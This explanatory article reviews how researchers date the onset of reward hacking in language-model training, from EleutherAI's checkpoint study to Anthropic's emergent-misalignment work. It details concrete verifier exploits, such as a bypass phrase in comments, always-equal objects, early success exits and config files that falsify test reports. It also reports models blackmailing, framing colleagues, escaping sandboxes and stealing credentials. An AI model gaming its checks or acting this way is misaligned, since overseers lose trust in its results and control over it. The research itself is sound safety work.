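# When does reward hacking begin? Onset markers in a training run and the lead times they produce

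## What reward hacking is, and what it means to date its start

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system earns a high score without doing the task that the score stands for. For instance, a model in training to write code may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Several research groups now try to predict when this will happen, which requires a way to decide when in training the hacking began. They have not agreed on one, and a warning signal that looks early under one study's rule can look late under another's.

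In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a batch of prompts and writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each one. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. One turn of this cycle is a training step. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of hacking in coding tasks, used 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt at a typical step, so such an update was based on 256 scored programs. Engineers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, which they can test later or train from again.

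### Proxy reward and gold reward

The score used in training is nearly always a proxy for what the designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward $R^*$, which the designers care about but cannot access, from the proxy reward $R$, which they train on instead. The proxy may be a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, or a set of automatic tests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". To check whether the proxy still reflects performance on the intended task, researchers compare it with a better measure, such as gold reward, a more trusted score of the task that they keep out of training and use only for checking.

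One problem in the SimHack experiments is to count the ways to colour a grid under certain rules, with worked examples in the prompt. A program earns full reward if it passes either the complete hidden test suite or just those examples. In one rollout, the model copied the example answers into its code, which returned 3 for a 1-by-1 grid, 6 for a 1-by-2 grid, 580,986 for a 5-by-5 grid and 0 for every other grid. This program earned the same proxy reward as a real solution, but a gold reward based on the hidden suite would be zero.

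The hack rate is the share of rollouts at a training step that are labelled "reward hack". If 64 of 256 rollouts are, the hack rate is 25%. The rate depends on who labels the rollouts and how. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can also edit the file that checks its answer. It counts a rollout as a hack when the check passes but the arithmetic is wrong. This definition excludes failed attempts to cheat and correct answers submitted with a rigged check. Deng and colleagues count both as hacks in the environment where their model can write its own tests. The same batch of rollouts could therefore have two hack rates, even before anyone chooses a threshold for onset.

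### What a start date is for

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, one of its frontier models. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and it added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour and changed the training environments. Choosing that checkpoint requires dating the start of the behaviour, so that the new run doesn't inherit it and no more good training is lost than necessary.

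Knowing when hacking starts also helps to decide when to end a run. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform that handles many training jobs at once. Its rule ends a job when the score on held-out tests has fallen at several evaluations in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. With a limit of two falls, the rule caught 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of the 93 jobs it ended were hacking. With a limit of four or more, it ended at most two jobs. Another rule, which cut off every job with a learned reward at a fixed point, stopped 64.5% of the healthy jobs. The accuracy figures for the first rule are inflated because the simulator defines hacking as a score that peaks and then declines, which is the pattern the rule detects. The effect of the limit is more likely to carry over to real runs.

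Researchers who compare training recipes (the starting model, the order of the prompts, the learning rate and so on) can find differences in when hacking starts that don't show up in the final model. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, ended with a hack rate of about 80% in all three cases, but it started hacking earlier when more of the examples showed cheating.

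Deng and colleagues also used predicted onset to choose among prompt orderings. In real runs, the four orderings they picked delayed onset by 96.6% on average, relative to four standard ones. Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe, so a single run is weak evidence of when a recipe's onset will occur. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset of five other runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average.

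### Alarms and lead time

The use that matters most here is scoring a warning. A precursor signal is a measurement that researchers expect to change before reward hacking begins, such as a reading taken from the model's internal activations. The alarm is the step at which the signal crosses a threshold of its own. Lead time is the distance between the two dates:

$$L = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

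Suppose a warning signal fires at step 300. If one rule dates onset to step 340, the lead time is +40 steps, enough time to save a checkpoint and look at some outputs. If a different rule dates onset to step 280, the lead time is −20 steps, so the same signal on the same run came too late.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a related problem, emergent misalignment, which is the tendency of a model to give harmful answers on many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice. Onset is the first checkpoint where more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned, and the alarm is the first checkpoint where a monitor of its activations predicted more than 6%. In 24 runs, the alarm came before onset four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and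 after it four times, for a mean lead of +0.4 steps. Another 12 runs never exceeded 6% misaligned answers. These runs are censored, meaning they ended before the onset marker fired, so they have no onset to subtract from and were left out of the calculation.

In that study, the researchers tested the model every ten steps, so an alarm "at the same checkpoint" as misalignment could have come several steps before or after it. The monitor also raised five flags that counted as false alarms because misaligned answers were still below 6% at those checkpoints. All five came in runs that later crossed that threshold, so whether they were errors or early warnings depends on where the threshold is set.

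Researchers also choose the alarm threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of one precursor signal for reward hacking, calls its threshold "descriptive" and reports that the alarm still comes before onset at nearby values.

### Why a run has no natural starting point

Reward hacking often doesn't begin at a particular training step, because the model may already have a small probability of hacking before reinforcement learning starts. By then it has seen a great deal of code, some of it bad. Suppose a model hacks in one rollout out of a thousand throughout training. An auditor who recorded the first observed hack as the start would get a date that depends on chance and on how many rollouts they read, even though the rate never changed. If they read all 256 rollouts at each step, they would have a 23% chance of finding a hack at any given step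 and a 92% chance of finding one within ten steps. If they read only 16 per step, they would wait about 63 steps on average.

The initial hack rate also does not determine how hacking develops. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher hack rate before training could take much longer to reach the stage where hacking dominates, while one that hardly hacked at first could discover the exploit and amplify it quickly. In the environment with visible examples, clear cases of copied answers were at first rare compared with ordinary wrong programs that happened to fit the examples, but copying later became dominant.

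Reward hacking rises over many steps, and not always steadily. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tests their code. From the first step, the models tried to do so in a large fraction of rollouts. These attempts mostly failed because the new tests contained checks that the models' own solutions could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models switched to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that pass whatever the code does, and hacking dominated from then on. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models.

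Reward hacking starts at step 0 in these runs if we count attempts, and takes over after step 25 if we count successes. Both dates are defensible, but the second depends on circumstances that the first does not capture, such as problem difficulty. On an easier mix of problems, one of the two models never reached the last stage.

Real performance does not always start to fall when reward hacking begins. In the runs of Khalifa and colleagues, some models stopped improving on the actual puzzle and then turned to the exploit, while others abandoned correct solutions they had been producing. A model that could barely solve the problems before hacking has little performance to lose, so its hack rate can reach its maximum without any visible damage. Performance can also fall before any hacking for unrelated reasons, such as a learning rate that is too high.

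*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to date the start of reward hacking. It rejects plotting the curves and picking the point where things seem to go wrong, on the ground that nobody can reproduce a visual judgement of noisy curves.

### Four families of onset marker

An onset marker is a rule for identifying one training step as the start of reward hacking. The rules in use fall into four types.

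A first-instance marker puts onset at the first step where an audit finds an exploit. It tends to give an early date, which depends on how many outputs the auditors read.

A prevalence marker waits until the hack rate reaches a set threshold. If $H_t$ is the hack rate at step $t$ and $\tau$ the threshold, then onset is

$$t_\tau = \min\{t : H_t \ge \tau\}$$

as Deng and colleagues write it. Everything turns on $\tau$ and on the labels behind $H_t$.

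A divergence marker places onset at the step where the gap between proxy reward and gold reward reaches a set size, or where gold reward stops rising. In its basic form, this marker doesn't require labels on individual rollouts, but it is only as reliable as the gold reward.

A performance marker places onset at the point where results on held-out tasks fall. *EvalStop* uses this type of marker in its stopping rule. Of the four types, it is the closest to what a user of the model would notice, but it can miss hacking throughout a run full of hacks if the held-out results hold up.

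### Onset within one episode

All four markers date a change in the model over the course of training. "Onset" can also mean the moment within an episode, a single attempt at a task, when the model switches from solving the task to gaming it. For an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits its work, an episode consists of many recorded steps, and the model's weights stay the same throughout.

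Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, dated onset in this sense. Their agents, which run on finished language models, had to reach a pass mark on research tasks and were not told to cheat. The researchers had a language model search 57 episodes that contained a hack for the first recorded step that showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. It found one in 51 of them. The median position was 71% of the way through the episode, and 30 of the 51 fell in the final third. The episodes had a median of eight recorded steps, so 71% corresponds to about the sixth. In 27 cases the tendency appeared after the agent came across something, such as evaluation labels in a readable file. In the other 24 it appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

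Dating onset within an episode also has a limitation, because the marker is only the first visible sign, and six hacked episodes showed none that the judge could place. An alarm at the sixth of eight steps may let a supervisor interrupt that attempt. It doesn't help in choosing a checkpoint to return to, because a model that hacks in every episode has a new onset in each one, however long ago in training it learned to hack.

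## The first exploit an audit finds: EleutherAI's checkpoint study

The date a first-instance marker gives depends on how many outputs the auditors read. A 2026 study by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, makes it possible to work out how much the date shifts. Its researchers measured one model's exploit rate at eight checkpoints, starting when exploits were still very rare.

### A fine-tuned model in place of a reinforcement learning run

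The study uses djinn, a set of about 1,200 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each solution goes through a secure checker and one with a deliberate flaw that only one type of exploit can use. A solution counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker and fails the secure one. In the type that EleutherAI calls "verifier logic override", the flawed checker skips every test when the submitted code contains the phrase BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK, even in a comment. Other types take more work. In "inspect module abuse", the checker holds the expected answers in its own variables while it runs the submission, and the model has to write code that reads them from the checker's running functions.

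EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on examples of 14 exploit types. It dropped two types whose problems were poor and tested the model on ten. The training was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, so the model never earned a reward. Every prompt also contained a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit. A language model wrote the hints to look like notes on the evaluation method, debugging logs or records of someone exploring the file system. The experiment is a stand-in for a reinforcement learning run, in which a model would normally have neither the examples nor the hints.

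The researchers tried reinforcement learning first. EleutherAI's earlier post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Fine-tuning let the researchers run many more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve, and avoided software problems that had delayed reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS.

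This substitution affects how fast the exploit rate rises. Fine-tuning on exploits pushes the rate up even if the model has never produced an exploit itself. In reinforcement learning, an exploit has to occur in a rollout and earn reward before training can strengthen it, so the rate can stay near zero for a long time. EleutherAI's curve is therefore a poor guide to when hacking would start in a real run, but it is still useful for working out what an audit would find at a given exploit rate.

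### The exploit rate at each checkpoint

EleutherAI saved checkpoints at logarithmic spacing, close together early in training and further apart later. The researchers generated 64 completions per problem at checkpoints 1, 6, 15, 25 and 44, and three per problem at checkpoints 76, 100 and 228, where exploits were common.

The exploit rate was 0.029% at checkpoint 1, or about one output in 3,400. It rose to 0.30% at checkpoint 6, 0.45% at 15, 1.1% at 25, 6.6% at 44, 35% at 76 and 61% at 228.

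The earliest figure is very uncertain. At checkpoint 1 the researchers saw two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.002% and 0.07%. The post is also inconsistent on some details. Two in 10,000 is 0.02%, a little below the rate in its results. Its methods section lists the evaluated checkpoints as steps 1, 5, 14, 27, 53, 74, 145 and 282, which differ from those in the results. One sentence describes the test problems as the training data, although the post states elsewhere that the training and test exploits did not overlap.

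### How the size of the audit sets the date

Suppose that each output has a probability $p$ of being an exploit. A single output is clean with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent outputs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that an audit of $n$ outputs finds at least one exploit is therefore

$$P(\text{find}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Applied to EleutherAI's rates, the formula gives the following.

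| Checkpoint | Exploit rate | Chance of finding one in 100 outputs | Chance of finding one in 10,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 3% | 94.5% | about 10,300 |
| 6 | 0.30% | 26% | over 99.9% | about 1,000 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 36% | over 99.9% | about 660 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 67% | over 99.9% | about 270 |
| 44 | 6.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 44 |
| 76 | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |

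An auditor who reads 10,000 outputs per checkpoint will probably date the start of hacking to checkpoint 1. An auditor who reads 100 per checkpoint from the same model has a 28% chance of having found an exploit by checkpoint 6, 54% by checkpoint 15 and 85% by checkpoint 25. The date of the first exploit found therefore depends on how many outputs the auditor reads as well as on the model.

If an audit of $n$ outputs finds no exploits, the true exploit rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 100 is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 3%, which is higher than the rate measured at checkpoint 25.

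A first-instance audit can find the same model safe or unsafe depending on how many outputs it samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

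The formula assumes that every output has the same chance of being an exploit, which is seldom true. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the more general form $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces the behaviour. A few queries with high $p_i$ can then account for most of the risk, and an audit that leaves them out will miss it.

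In EleutherAI's study, the two exploits at checkpoint 1 were a verifier logic override and an "argument injection leak", in which the checker passes the expected answer to any function written to accept it. Four other, generally more complicated types produced no exploits before checkpoint 25. An auditor who sampled only those four would date onset at least 24 steps later than one who sampled every type.

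That later date also depends on the size of the audit. The four types covered 62 problems, and with 64 completions each, that gives 3,968 outputs per checkpoint. Finding no exploits at checkpoint 15 means only that the rate was probably below 0.076%. The measured rate at checkpoint 25 was 0.099%, or about four exploits. The model may have been producing exploits of these types earlier, at a rate too low for the audit to detect.

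Finding an exploit does not show that hacking will become common, either. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on maths problems, with a second language model as the judge. Some judges of this kind accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. Before training, 19 of the model's 174,760 responses matched one of 14 known patterns of worthless answer. During a 300-step training run, the model produced five such responses in 76,800 rollouts, and hacking never became common. An auditor who read every rollout and counted these responses as exploits would still have recorded an onset.

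Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model by fine-tuning before they could study hacking. They dated onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations at which the share of exploits was at least five percentage points above its starting value. By then, in the main runs where this happened, the model had already been rewarded for between 234 and 804 exploits of the kind that took over. One later run began with an expected 4.3 rewarded exploits per step, so a full audit would almost certainly have dated onset to the first step, whereas the researchers' marker dated it to step 40.

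Auditors who read different numbers of outputs can agree on an onset date if they estimate the exploit rate and wait for it to reach a level that the smallest audit can measure. This prevalence marker gives a later date than the first exploit found, and the delay depends on how fast the exploit rate climbs from one threshold to the next.

### Accidental and deliberate exploits

EleutherAI also searched the reasoning that the model wrote before each exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word for 75% of the exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% at checkpoint 15 and 17% at checkpoint 44. When such words did appear, the median position of the first one was 74% of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 and 41% at checkpoint 44. The researchers concluded that early exploits looked "accidental" and began to look "deliberate" only later.

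The figure for checkpoint 6 rests on four exploits, three of which had none of the words. The figures for checkpoint 15 (35 of 56) and checkpoint 44 (32 of 192) are much more reliable and show the same change. But a word search is a crude test of intent, since a model can plan to cheat without using any word on the list.

Code can pass a flawed checker by accident. In EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement learning runs, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the checker's tests were too weak to catch. For the later study, the researchers left two exploit types out of their main analyses because poor code often triggers them: writing the expected outputs into the program, and running so slowly that the checker times out and passes the solution. They judged that the remaining eight types required the model to reason about the flaw. Even so, a hint that looks like a specification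 might lead a model to use one of these exploits unintentionally. In one type, the checker runs only the test cases that the submission supplies. A model that takes this for a normal requirement could write tests that match its own wrong answers, and pass.

Onset comes later if it requires intent. Multiplying each exploit rate by the share of exploits that contain exploit-related words gives a rough rate of deliberate hacking, which rises about 33-fold, from 0.17% at checkpoint 15 to 5.5% at checkpoint 44. The rate of exploits without those words rises about fourfold over the same period, from 0.28% to 1.1%. An audit of 100 outputs at checkpoint 15 has a 36% chance of finding at least one exploit, but only about a 16% chance of finding one that looks deliberate.

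Researchers need better evidence of intent than single words. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of agents that cheat at games, uses reasoning in which the model acknowledges the rules and dismisses the legitimate options before cheating. It also uses repetition, since an agent that had hacked once in an episode almost always did so again, which would be unlikely by chance. An auditor could apply a similar test to EleutherAI's data by checking whether exploits cluster on the same problems across the 64 completions.

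Whether an onset date should require intent depends on how the date will be used. Leaving out accidental exploits makes sense for finding when a model became willing to cheat. It is riskier for predicting the course of a reinforcement learning run, because the checker rewards accidental and deliberate exploits equally and training strengthens both, so later hacking may grow out of the accidents.

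### Exploits that leave no sign in the text

Reading a model's reasoning can also fail to reveal cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The models learned to copy the answer while writing reasoning that looked like an honest attempt. A language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating missed many of these cases.

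The researchers' own method, TRACE, cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, makes it answer immediately, and records the average reward. A model that copies the answer earns the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while an honest model needs most of it. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept, and it rose sharply when a model began to hack. Wang and colleagues flag a response as a hack if its score is above the model's average before training. If the model already hacks before training, this threshold is too high and the method misses more hacks.

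Hidden hacks delay a first-instance marker. If an auditor recognises only a share $d$ of the exploits they read, the chance of finding one falls to $1-(1-dp)^n$. At checkpoint 25, an auditor who reads 100 outputs and recognises one exploit in ten has about a 10% chance of finding any, compared with 67% for an auditor who recognises every exploit. EleutherAI avoided this problem because its secure checker labels each solution without regard to the reasoning. Auditors of an ordinary training run rarely have a checker that is secure against flaws they don't know about.

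### Importance sampling as a warning signal

EleutherAI wanted to detect a rise in a model's tendency to hack before anyone could observe the hacking. As an early signal, it estimated the exploit rate by importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference in probability.

The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor, on exploit solutions without any reasoning. When they let the donor reason before answering, it still produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually stated the plan. They placed the first few words of this reasoning at the start of the original model's own reasoning and let that model finish. Each exploit that followed counted according to a weight, the probability of the opening under the original model divided by its probability under the donor. For one problem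 and $m$ samples, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the opening, $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the original model and the donor, and $E_i$ is 1 if the completion is an exploit and 0 otherwise. If the donor writes a certain opening one time in ten and the original model one time in 100,000, each exploit that follows it adds only 0.0001 to the sum.

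The openings must lead to exploits and also be ones the original model might plausibly write. The donor's five-word openings led to exploits 4.1% of the time at checkpoint 1, and the original model assigned them a probability of roughly one in seven million. Openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for EleutherAI were hundreds of thousands of times less probable and led to exploits 0.5% of the time.

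The method's estimates of the exploit rate failed when they were most needed. They were about 100,000 times too low at checkpoint 1, 60 times too low at checkpoint 6 and 90,000 times too low at checkpoint 15. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of a thousand while the measured rate was rising. By checkpoint 76 it had overshot to 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the general problem under-coverage. If the sampling source seldom produces the paths by which the original model usually reaches the event, the estimate will usually be far too low and occasionally far too high.

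The word search explains this result. The donor's openings start the model on a plan to cheat, but most early exploits came from reasoning without one, so the method was sampling the wrong kind of exploit. Importance sampling can work at similar rates with a better source. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They sampled from the target model itself, with its internal activations shifted towards harmful answers, and could blend the unshifted model back in so that any output the target might produce could still be sampled.

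The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more informative than their size. For each exploit type, the researchers fitted a line to the estimates from the earliest checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a type which crossed the threshold had a steeper slope than one which did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to 5 or 6 and 1.00 with those up to 12 or 14. Predictions based on openings from Claude scored 0.27 and 0.52 at the same points.

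EleutherAI regards these results as promising but inconclusive, because the prediction task was too easy. Six of the 16 cases crossed the threshold, and only two of the ten that did not came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from control training on unrelated data, so the test mostly measured whether the signal could distinguish a model that had been shown exploits from one that had not. The training and test exploits also resembled each other in style and format, while the control data looked quite different. The donor had learned from the same exploit types used in the test, whereas a model in a real reinforcement learning run might find an exploit that nobody was monitoring. EleutherAI also chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no other.

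The study measures how well the signal ranks exploit types but sets no alarm threshold, so it contains no lead times. Treating checkpoint 14, where the AUC reached 1.00, as the alarm gives rough estimates. The average exploit rate passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, 30 to 62 steps after the alarm. An auditor who reads 10,000 outputs per checkpoint finds the first exploit at checkpoint 1, 13 steps before the alarm, so the lead time is −13 steps. For an auditor who reads 100, the median first find is at checkpoint 15. That is a lead time of one step, and the post's two lists of checkpoints differ by at least that much.

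## Two per cent of episodes: Anthropic's production coding environments

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used a prevalence marker with a low threshold, defining onset as the first training step in which the model hacks successfully in more than 2% of episodes. They wanted to know whether and when a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

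### The loopholes and the comparison run

The researchers trained models on coding environments with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's production training. Three tricks let a program pass the tests on any problem. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests check its answer, or add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

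The researchers helped the models find these hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by first fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents, which are invented articles and posts that mention the hacks. In a comparison run, they penalised hacking.

The researchers also ran six evaluations of misaligned behaviour unrelated to the coding tasks. Some consist of questions about the model's goals and values. In the Monitor Disruption scenario, the model can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. In Frame Colleague, it can fabricate evidence against a human colleague for its own benefit. The mean of the six scores rose at the step where hacking passed 2% of episodes, and it stayed flat in the run that penalised hacking.

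The flat run is good evidence that the rise came from hacking rather than from reinforcement learning on code in general. But besides removing hacking, a penalty trains the model against cheating, which could itself hold misalignment down. A cleaner control closes the loopholes without changing the rest of the training.

### What the 2% counts

The marker counts only successful hacks, so a model that keeps trying a trick that doesn't work, as Wu and Tang's models did early on, has not reached onset.

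The number of hacks needed to exceed 2% depends on how many episodes a step contains. In a step of fewer than 50, a single hack is enough, so the rule becomes a first-instance marker. In a step of 256, the number of rollouts Deng and colleagues typically used, it takes six. A model with a steady hack rate of 1% would produce six or more by chance in about 4.5% of such steps, and would have a 60% chance of crossing the marker at least once within 20 steps. In a step of 4,096 episodes, the same model would produce about 41 hacks and need 82, so a false onset would be very unlikely. The marker works best with large steps, or with a rule that the rate must stay above 2% for several steps in a row.

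### Why a low threshold suits a fast loophole

Each of the three tricks works on every problem, so one lucky discovery pays off everywhere. The training algorithm then amplifies it. GRPO, a common choice, compares the answers to one prompt with each other. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that a share $h$ of the group hacks and earns 1, while all other answers fail and earn 0. Each hack then receives an advantage, the weight with which training reinforces it, of

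$$A_{\text{hack}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}}$$

A single hack in a group of 16 answers has an advantage of 3.9. The advantage falls to 1 per hack when half the group hacks, and to zero when all 16 do, because no answer is then better than the others. Rare hacks therefore get the strongest reinforcement per answer, particularly on hard problems where honest attempts seldom succeed.

A low threshold catches this process while most of the model's answers are still honest. The delay until a higher threshold depends on the speed of the climb. As a simple model, suppose that the odds of hacking, $H/(1-H)$, double every $d$ steps. The time between a lower threshold $a$ and a higher threshold $b$ is then

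$$t_b - t_a = d\,\log_2\frac{b\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-b)}$$

| Odds of hacking double every | Steps from 0.1% to 2% | Steps from 2% to 10% | Steps from 2% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 steps | 22 | 12 | 28 |
| 20 steps | 87 | 49 | 112 |

With a doubling time of one step, it hardly matters whether researchers mark onset when 2% of rollouts are hacks or when 50% are, as Deng and colleagues do in one version. With a doubling time of five steps, an alarm that fires ten steps after the 2% mark has a lead time of −10 steps under the 2% rule and +18 under the 50% rule.

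### How close is "at the same time"?

If the misalignment score climbs in proportion to the hack rate and ends 12 percentage points above its starting value, it will have risen by only 0.24 points when hacking reaches 2%. With 100 answers for each of six evaluations, that is one or two extra misaligned answers in 600, too few to distinguish from noise. A visible rise at the marked step therefore means either that the hack rate climbed from 2% to 50% very quickly, or that misalignment grew faster than hacking did.

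The evaluation schedule also limits how precisely researchers can time the onset of misalignment. If they evaluate the model every ten steps and the odds of hacking double every step, hacking can climb from 2% to 50% between two evaluations. The misalignment score would then be low at one and high at the next, whether hacking or misalignment began first. Nghiem and colleagues' ten-step checkpoints caused the same problem. To show that misalignment starts at the same time as hacking, and not five steps before or after, researchers would need several evaluations during the climb.

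GRPO also gives a reason to expect misalignment to lag slightly behind the 2% mark. One group's combined push towards hacking is the share of hacks, $h$, times their advantage, which equals $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$ and peaks when half the group hacks. If misalignment is a by-product of these updates, most of it should build up around the middle of the rise in hacking, after the 2% mark. If hacking rises steeply, this lag would be a few steps and easy to miss.

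Jose and Stastny (2026) provide some support for this account in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with tests they had made incorrect, so a correct program fails and a pass almost always means a hack. Misalignment rose as hacking began, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The hacking runs ended with a hack rate of about 100%. They point out that once every answer in a group hacks, the advantages are near zero and the model stops updating, so each run gets roughly one transition's worth of hacking updates, however early the transition comes. In models they had first fine-tuned on synthetic documents, misalignment stayed flat after hacking saturated.

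The curves can't show whether hacking or misalignment began first, because they average over runs. If five runs jumped from no hacking to constant hacking at steps 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, the average rate would jump to 20% at step 8, passing both a 2% and a 10% threshold, and reach 60% at step 12. Average misalignment would climb over the same stretch even if it trailed hacking by a step or two in every run. Lining up the runs by the step at which hacking began in each, before averaging, would make such a lag visible.

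### Hacking without the rise

The coincidence also depends on what the model is told about hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models hacked without becoming broadly misaligned when the prompt described hacking as acceptable during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny reproduced this result, and their models' misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. Two runs can therefore have the same 2% onset date even if only one becomes misaligned.

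Misalignment can also appear before reward hacking. Jose and Stastny used synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping they would have the same effect as the prompt. Fine-tuning on these documents raised the model's score on Monitor Disruption from about 0 to about 0.9 before any reinforcement learning. A marker based on that evaluation would date misalignment to before step 1. Excluding that evaluation, hacking raised the average score of these models from 0.298 to 0.432, but raised the average score of models not trained on the documents only from 0.265 to 0.298.

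Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, replicated Anthropic's study with mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and competitive programming problems with the same three loopholes, selecting problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to hack in most configurations. With synthetic documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models never did, so the GPT-OSS runs are censored.

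Only one run in the replication provides evidence about timing. For an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters, the post plots the hack rate and the misalignment rate at every checkpoint, but it does not set an onset threshold or measure the gap between the two rises. The researchers also describe this model as one of their most misaligned, so it is a favourable case. For every other run, they evaluated a single checkpoint, picked by hand from just after hacking peaked. That can show whether a model is misaligned after it has learned to hack, but not when it became misaligned.

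One seed of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had a mean misalignment score of 12.8%. It framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but its rates on the other three evaluations reported were between 2.5% and 5.5%. The researchers had dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations as unsuitable for open models, and the mean is consistent with counting those two as zero. Frame Colleague accounts for about 84% of the total, so any rise in this model's mean would mostly show when that one behaviour changed. The control, in which Golechha and colleagues disabled the hacks and did not penalise them, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which made this model's increase less clearly significant.

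In some runs of the replication, hacking began more than once. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack, collapsed to almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. A rule that defines onset as the first step above 2% would record only the first rise. If misalignment appeared during the second rise, it would seem to have started long after hacking did.

Another experiment found hacking with almost no misalignment. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments without telling them about the hacks. Both models found exploits anyway, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On Anthropic's six evaluations, both scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption at both points. Fine-tuning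 the models on bad examples did produce broad misalignment, so they are capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat, but they can't rule out that their training was too weak.

The choice of evaluations may explain part of the disagreement. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Researchers who tracked this model only by asking about its values might have recorded an onset of hacking but not of misalignment.

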